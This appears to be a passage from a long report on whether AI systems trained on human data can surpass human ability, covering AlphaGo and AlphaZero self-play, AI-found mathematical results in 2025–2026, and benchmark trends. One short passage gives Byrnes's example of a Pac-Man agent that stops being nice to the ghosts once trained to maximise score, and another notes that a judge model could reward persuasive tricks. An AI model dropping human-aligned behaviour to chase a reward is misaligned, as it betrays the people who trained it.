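According to Google DeepMind (2017), the early versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. One neural network learned to predict the human player's next move, and reinforcement learning then improved it. A second network learned to predict the winner from a given position, using games the first network played against itself. During a match, a tree search used the first network to decide which moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

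AlphaGo Master also started from human games, then improved by self-play. In January 2017 it won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. Later that year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games at all. They rated the versions by having them play each other:

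| Program | Trained on human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. That figure is rough because ratings based on programs playing each other tend to be too high. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to reduce this bias.

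AlphaGo Master is the closest parallel to current language models, which also start from human data and then train on rewards. Its 60 wins show that a system can start by imitating people and still become far better than they are. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, but this doesn't prove that the human games held Master back, because Master also differed from Zero in using board features designed by people and an older way of evaluating positions.

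### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. At first the network's weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there.
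2. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its predictions towards the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

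At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of times it has tried all the moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours or that the search has rarely tried.

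Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the second move leads to better positions, so it runs 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, 300 on the first and 100 on the third. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards 19%, 75% and 6%. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can improve on them further.

The penalty for the move probabilities is −ln *p*, averaged over the search's choices. Language models have the same kind of penalty in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore learns by imitation too, but it imitates its own search, which usually plays much better than the network does alone. As the network improves, the search it imitates also improves, whereas a fixed collection of human games can't.

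After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. By the end of that run, the network could choose moves without any search and play almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which had searched with 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore built much of the benefit of search into the network itself, though searching still added more than 2,100 rating points.

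### Predicting human moves and playing well

Silver and colleagues also tested directly what learning from people contributes. They trained a network with the same design to predict moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games that they had kept out of training. They then compared it with the self-taught networks on professional games:

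| | Trained on human games | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat the human-trained one after less than 24 hours of training when each used its network to guide a search. (The paper shows the human-trained player's rating on a graph but doesn't give the number.) The paper's table also shows that the self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, although a sentence in the main text states the opposite.

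This is strong evidence that predicting people and performing well are different skills. When a professional plays a poor move, the best predictor of human play will predict that move, and a player that chooses a better one will fail to match the professional.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data's quality from the effect of its quantity. The human games came from amateurs, so a network trained on equally many professional games might have played better. The self-taught network also had far more games to learn from. Both differences are advantages of self-play, which can keep producing games of rising quality. But because of them, the experiment doesn't show how strong a player could become by imitating the best people with unlimited examples.

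Self-play also rediscovered much of what people already knew. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that professionals had not played. It learned surprisingly late to understand ladders, a kind of chase across the board that is among the first things human beginners learn. The order in which people learn ideas is therefore a poor guide to the order in which a program will learn them.

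### Move 37

The most famous example of a program departing from human practice is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid such a move that far from the edge because it lets the opponent secure too much territory. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui said it was "not a human move" and came to think it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game.

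David Silver later said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had learned from human games. It chose the move anyway because its search rated the continuations it examined as better for AlphaGo than those after more familiar moves.

The formula above shows how a search can overcome such a low probability. Suppose the network gives a familiar move a probability of 40%. After 100 simulations, 60 of them on that move, its bonus is about 66 times that of an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000. After a million simulations, 900,000 of them on the familiar move, the untried move's bonus is about 225 times that of the familiar one. If the search then tries the move and it leads to good positions, the search will keep returning to it. Silver and colleagues say that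 AlphaGo Fan selected moves to examine in almost the same way.

Move 37 gives some support to both sides of the argument about elicitation. The network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000, so 10,000 random samples would have had about a 63% chance of including it. In that sense, the search brought out a move the network could already produce. But the network's probabilities did not show that this move was better than the thousands of bad moves it would also play occasionally. A plan that needed five moves this unlikely in a row would have a probability of one in 10²⁰. Sampling would in practice never find it, but a search that evaluates each position along the way might.

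### AlphaZero and its human students

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, using the same algorithm for each game. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its chess match against Stockfish, as *Truth from Zero* reports.

Chess programs such as Stockfish were far stronger than any human before AlphaZero learned the game through self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that earlier programs became superhuman only after experts put great effort into tuning them for chess. Those experts couldn't play nearly as well as the programs they built. They supplied rules of thumb for judging positions, and the computer applied these to far more positions than a person could examine. AlphaZero's advance was to learn its own way of judging positions, starting from only the rules.

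Some of what AlphaZero learned can be taught to people. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

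Four players are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions. Still, the result suggests that at least part of AlphaZero's advantage comes from ideas that the best human players can understand but hadn't found. The human record of chess therefore didn't contain everything people could learn about the game.

### What self-play needs

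Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero received. It had the exact rules, which let it work out the position after any sequence of moves, and a way of scoring the final position. It also had the layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

Human Go players usually stop when they agree on who controls which areas, and ordinary scoring rules can give unclear results if a game stops too early. So during training, AlphaGo Zero used a version of the rules that lets a program score any final position.

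Simulation also has to be fast. If the 4.9 million games in the first run averaged 200 moves, the program ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. A laboratory would need more than 13,000 years to run 4.9 million day-long experiments one after another.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A copy of the current program wins about half the games, whether both are beginners or far better than any human. Every game therefore has a winner to learn from. A language model practising on a fixed set of hard problems may fail every attempt and learn nothing, as happens in zero-advantage groups.

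Few uses of language meet all these conditions:

| Task | Exact rules | Automatic final score | Cheap attempts | Matched opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go or chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not built in |
| Programming with unit tests | Yes | Partly | Usually | Not built in |
| Translation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Arguing a court case | Partly | No | No | Yes |
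| Developing a drug | No | Eventually | No | No |

Some sceptics about AI progress conclude that self-play will rarely produce large gains outside games. They accept that a slow search can generate good examples for training a faster network, and that repeating this worked spectacularly well in Go. But a Go program has everything it needs to find out whether a move was good, and a translator has no such test. If two copies of a model shared a misunderstanding of an idiom, they could translate the same novel and judge each other's work for years without correcting it. The sceptics allow that programming might be an exception.

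Adding an opponent doesn't solve the problem if there is no reliable way to decide who won. For example, two copies of a model could argue opposite sides of a court case, and a third model could pick the winner. Training would then reward whatever persuaded the third model, which might be a sound argument or a clever trick.

This is a good argument against expecting AlphaZero's success to repeat itself in every field. It has less bearing on whether language models will exceed people in some fields. A model can learn from a verifier without an opponent, so learning to write proofs and code requires only some of the conditions in the table. Even a few such fields could matter a great deal if they include writing software or finding security flaws. The conditions also have no particular connection with human ability, because they concern how easily and reliably someone can test an attempt, and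 people are experts at many things that are hard to test.

### Copying a player and copying its progress

Byrnes uses AlphaZero to argue that imitation leaves out something that people and self-play programs both have. He made the argument in an online exchange with someone who hoped to build safe AI by pure imitation and who relied on Cohen and Hutter's case that imitation is safe.

Byrnes agrees that copying a snapshot of AlphaZero is easy. A transformer trained on a leading chess program's evaluations, which plays without searching ahead, has reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. But Byrnes thinks the process that makes the player better is hard to copy.

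Byrnes imagines training AlphaZero by self-play until its chess rating reaches 2500, then stopping. A transformer learns to imitate the whole record of that improvement from saved versions rated 0 to 2500. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and prompt it to continue the trend. AlphaZero would have reached 3500 with more self-play, but Byrnes is confident that the transformer couldn't. AlphaZero improves by repeatedly running searches, playing out games and changing its weights. He doesn't think a network with fixed weights could reproduce millions of such steps just by predicting what comes next.

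In the same way, Byrnes expects an imitator to copy what people know about a subject today, but not the years of learning that would help them understand it much better. He thinks such a model can imitate how people work things out over seconds, but not over weeks or months.

Byrnes's opponent thought he was underestimating imitation. They agreed that the transformer in the example would fail, but when Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitation systems, they said such a system would work. They said it would need a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero, but not the same search or training process. People learn, they argued, so a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person should also learn.

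Another participant described how a language model could run AlphaZero's loop by writing it out as text. A Go board has 361 points, so the model could record a position and its estimated values in several hundred tokens. A model that can handle 200,000 tokens at once could consider 14 moves and 14 replies to each, or 196 positions. It would use these to revise its estimate of the original position, and training on the revised estimate would improve its next attempt.

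Byrnes had few objections to this proposal because it includes changing the model's weights. He claimed that some process must change the weights as the system learns, and that a system with such a process no longer learns only by imitating people. The two sides therefore disagree more about what pure imitation could achieve than about what AI could eventually do.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes the same argument with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. Byrnes grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computation could discover the program's learning method and keep applying it, but he argues that a real transformer can't. Some researchers claim to have trained models on another program's progress so that the models learn how to learn. Byrnes replies that these models may only have copied the strategies the other program eventually found. To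 test this, he suggests cutting off the training data before that program has finished improving, then checking whether the model goes on to surpass everything in the data.

One reader reported a small result of roughly this kind. A network learned to imitate a simple method for finding which of several slot machines pays best. Its training records were 50 steps long, but it kept learning successfully up to the 100th step. That method only needs to track how often each machine pays out, whereas improving at chess from a rating of 2500 to 3500 requires discovering new ideas and building on them. The result shows that a network with fixed weights can sometimes continue a learning process beyond the length of its examples, but it is weak evidence about the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.

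If Byrnes is right, the limit on pure imitation is little reassurance about systems that keep learning in other ways. He gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If developers then train it to maximise its score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts.

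## Results beyond the human record from language models with automatic checkers

A reliable checker can score a language model's outputs without human judgment, as the rules of Go scored AlphaGo Zero's games. Systems built this way have now solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. These results are the most direct evidence against a ceiling at human ability, but many come from companies that have disclosed little about their methods.

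### Proposing, checking and trying again

The method is the repeated search described earlier, in which a language model proposes programs, constructions or proofs and a checker scores them. The best ones shape the next round, as part of the model's prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, or as training data.

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then puts earlier programs from a database in a prompt and asks a language model to change them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and only the best correct ones enter the database. Keeping only the top scorers could soon fill the database with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for instance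 by letting several groups of programs evolve separately.

One of its results concerns the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Six coins fit around a seventh on a table, and 12 balls fit around another in ordinary space. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions. The record was 592 balls, found by Mikhail Ganzhinov in 2022, until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported an arrangement with 593.

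Checking AlphaEvolve's result takes only school geometry. Two balls that touch the central one don't overlap if their directions from the centre are at least 60° apart. AlphaEvolve gave these directions as 593 points with whole-number coordinates, and no two points are closer together than the farthest point is to the centre. So in the triangle formed by any two points and the centre, the side joining the two points is at least as long as each of the other sides. The angle at the centre is opposite that side, so it is the triangle's largest angle (or ties for it) and must be at least 60°. A computer has to check that none of the 175,528 distances between pairs of points is less than the largest distance from the centre. It can do this without rounding because the coordinates are whole numbers.

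One extra ball is a small improvement, and the check doesn't show that 594 is impossible. But mathematicians had wanted to beat the record, and the check leaves no doubt that AlphaEvolve did. The problem also suits this kind of search because partial progress can be scored. An arrangement of 590 balls is better than one of 589, whereas a proof with even one gap is invalid.

The loop doesn't depend on any particular company's model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

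### From FunSearch to AlphaProof

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, another DeepMind system, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in Nature in January 2024. FunSearch looked for cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. The largest cap set people had found in eight dimensions contained 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512. FunSearch improved its results by running the programs its language model wrote, discarding most of them and showing the model the best. Its developers did not train the model on the problem.

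AlphaGeometry, from the same month, paired a language model with a program that deduces consequences from the rules of geometry. When the program could deduce nothing more, the model suggested an extra point or line to add to the diagram. DeepMind trained the model on about 100 million computer-generated examples and no human solutions.

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind trained it like AlphaZero, using AlphaProof's own checked proofs as training data. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People already knew how to solve those problems, so this was not a result beyond the human record. It is more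 relevant to the data claim, because machines had produced and checked much of what these systems learned from.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Two years later, AI systems were solving well-known open problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

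It is hard to judge a system's ability from announcements like these. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. Outsiders often don't know how many problems a model tried, what the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already published.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that avoids most of these faults. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He picked the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. He required that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. By his estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

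Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had mathematical software and an offline library of papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access and no human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checked that the proof established exactly the given statement, with no extra assumptions.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra ran with almost twice the intended budget because Epoch AI, which ran the test, didn't yet know the model's prices and used an older model's instead. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

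Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
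| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any. If Astra's average chance of success on those attempts had been as high as 2%, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all 172 failing.

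Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in Problem 1, which he traced to 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 are such sets, but the second has a smaller largest member. With *n* numbers, repeated doubling gives a largest member of 0.5 × 2^*n*. The best construction people had found reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^*n*, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that for any such fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest member falls below it.

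The test may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked.

Progress since then has been quick. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, whether by people or by AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

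### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the fluid is under a smooth external force, and the work used roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says that writing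 and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, and that the result settles the problem in one of the forms the official rules accept. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

With a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but someone must still check that the formal statement expresses the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of ten earlier OpenAI results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof still needed review. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

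It is harder to establish that the model worked independently than that the proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been nearing a solution themselves. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

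Even if the model worked independently, people might have solved the problem soon anyway. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can do frontier mathematics than that it can do mathematics people could not.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These numbers don't give a success rate, because a family can include several results and OpenAI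 chose which results to publish.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is important for understanding which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. Another paper claims to prove a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians usually need months or years to confirm results this significant.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the others, and some of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

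Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. Experts can't have read all 722 papers carefully within a day, so the low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said its involvement did not validate the results.

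OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The evidence for these three sets of results differs a good deal:

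| Results | Formal checking | Expert review | Still only claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős solutions | Lean proofs of all five, checked by Epoch | Bloom has written informal explanations | None of the five |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof published by OpenAI | Several mathematicians think it correct; the prize review remains | That the model owed nothing to Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| October manuscripts | Lean proofs of about 42% of main results | Too early for most papers | Most results without Lean proofs, and the single-prompt account |

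### A disputed enzyme

Outside mathematics, a program can seldom confirm a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had made this discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART but doesn't know what it does. When Anthropic announced the discovery, no outside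 scientists had reviewed its paper.

The enzyme had appeared in earlier studies. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* reports that what Anthropic claimed as new was the repeats and the additional protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He said his group had found these enzymes in 2022 and their associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said Claude had found on its own.

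Mestre had also worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian account of New York Times reporting. He worried that Anthropic had used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

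Both accounts could be true. Mestre's group may have made the discovery without publishing it, and Claude may have made it again from public data. In that case, Claude did in hours what had taken specialists much longer, but it didn't go beyond what people had already found. If Claude had learned from the drafts, the result would show even less about its ability. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without access to Anthropic's training data.

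### Telling a discovery from a rediscovery

A problem can look open only because few people know the solution. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. Finding them was useful, but they were already part of the human record.

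Epoch's test guards against this in several ways. Bloom chose the problems before the models attempted them, and most had received a lot of attention from mathematicians, so an overlooked solution is unlikely. Epoch says that, going by the dates developers publish, the training data of every model it has tested ended before anyone solved any of the 68. The models also had no internet access. These precautions can't rule out a solution in an obscure paper or unpublished draft, but five such oversights among problems this prominent would be a remarkable coincidence.

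A new proof may contain no new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom considers the unit distance conjecture and two others exceptions, since mathematicians had written many papers about them.

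One example is Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. The conjecture is that a network of points joined by lines must contain every possible tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size if it has more than a certain number of lines. Astra's proof counts the ways to put all the points in order and mark one that is joined to the first. If some tree were missing, this count could not exceed a certain limit, but in a network with that many lines it always does.

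Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Its brevity suggests that people already had the necessary tools but had not combined them this way in 64 years. Astra's three proofs of problem 126 are also elementary. Problem 571 may be different, because its proof is the hardest of the five and nobody yet understands how it relates to earlier work.

The clearest cases look like new combinations of familiar mathematics. They go well beyond what a model managed in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, where it struggled to connect two facts from different experts. They are not yet good evidence that a model can invent the kind of concept that opens up a field. But much human research also combines known techniques, so dismissing Astra's proofs on this ground would mean dismissing many good papers by people.

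### How much people contributed

AlphaEvolve relies heavily on its users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. An evaluator that tolerates rounding errors, for example, might reward an invalid arrangement in which balls overlap very slightly. Whoever wrote the evaluator therefore deserves part of the credit for an AlphaEvolve result.

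In Epoch's test, people contributed less. Erdős and others had posed the problems, Bloom had chosen them, and people had written or reviewed the Lean statements. Astra did the rest without guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this leaves out much of what mathematicians do, since finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

Choosing the question may matter a great deal for AI too. One of OpenAI's ten results from August proved that nonsofic groups exist, algebraic objects that mathematicians had long sought. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the older models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then also proved it in ordinary chat sessions. They might have been able to prove it before anyone asked, although knowing that a proof exists makes it much easier to decide what to look for.

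Some mathematicians suspect that the model behind the October manuscripts also chose some of the problems itself. Infobae reports that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain problems, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

### Which of the three claims the results refute

The results refute the conclusion people draw from the three claims, though they don't refute any of the claims outright. A system that learned from human writing has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Astra's five solutions to Erdős problems are enough to establish this, and readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept them, because Epoch ran the tests and a program checked the proofs.

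OpenAI's results don't refute the strict form of the prediction claim, because OpenAI trained its models with rewards as well as by prediction. FunSearch comes closer to a fair test, since its language model learned nothing from the search, but it still needed an evaluator to select the good programs. Someone who holds the prediction claim can reasonably attribute FunSearch's success to the evaluator. Even so, the claim offers little reassurance about safety, because developers can add an evaluator wherever they can build one.

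The data claim looks weaker than it did in 2024. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof show that machines can produce useful training data in mathematics without people writing more. But refuting the claim would require tracing the recent gains to such data, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training for outsiders to do that.

The elicitation claim remains untested here because nobody outside OpenAI can sample Astra's base model. That model might already be able to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture once in a million attempts. At $363 per attempt, the cost of Astra's successful one, finding the proof by sampling would cost about $363 million. If the base model can do this, reward training elicited the ability instead of creating it, but no mathematician had shown that ability since 1962.

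## Comparisons of current systems with human experts

If learning from human text caps AI systems near human ability, their progress should slow as they approach expert level. General benchmark scores show no such slowdown so far. Results from direct comparisons with people are more mixed and depend heavily on how easy the work is to check.

### The trend in general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

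GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 162. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use reward training to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen linearly, by about 14 points a year. The pace did not visibly change after GPT-5, with a rise of 13.4 points in the eleven months before it and 12.5 in the ten months after. No model beat Fable 5 between June and 1 September, when Epoch's data end, but o1's record stood for longer in early 2025.

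Progress was slower before reasoning models. Epoch AI found that two connected lines fit the records from December 2021 to December 2025 better than one, with the slope rising in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The change roughly coincides with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning.

Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They had also learned from people's preferences, so their record doesn't show the effect of imitation alone. Still, other methods seem to be taking over, as Cotton-Barratt expected, although progress with them has so far been faster, not slower.

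Unreleased models may be improving even faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's progress in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The rising line is weaker evidence against a ceiling near human ability than a flat line would have been for one, because the index doesn't show where experts would score. Some of the gains may come from tests on which systems were still far below experts.

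### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics offers a clearer test. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model scored about 6%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model. LLM Reference lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a test that Epoch ran later that month.

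Part of the rise in scores comes from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that by January 2026 Epoch had found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grading program. In June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its page on the new set. A model that solves a problem correctly still gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores probably understate what the models could do, and the models improved less than the figures suggest.

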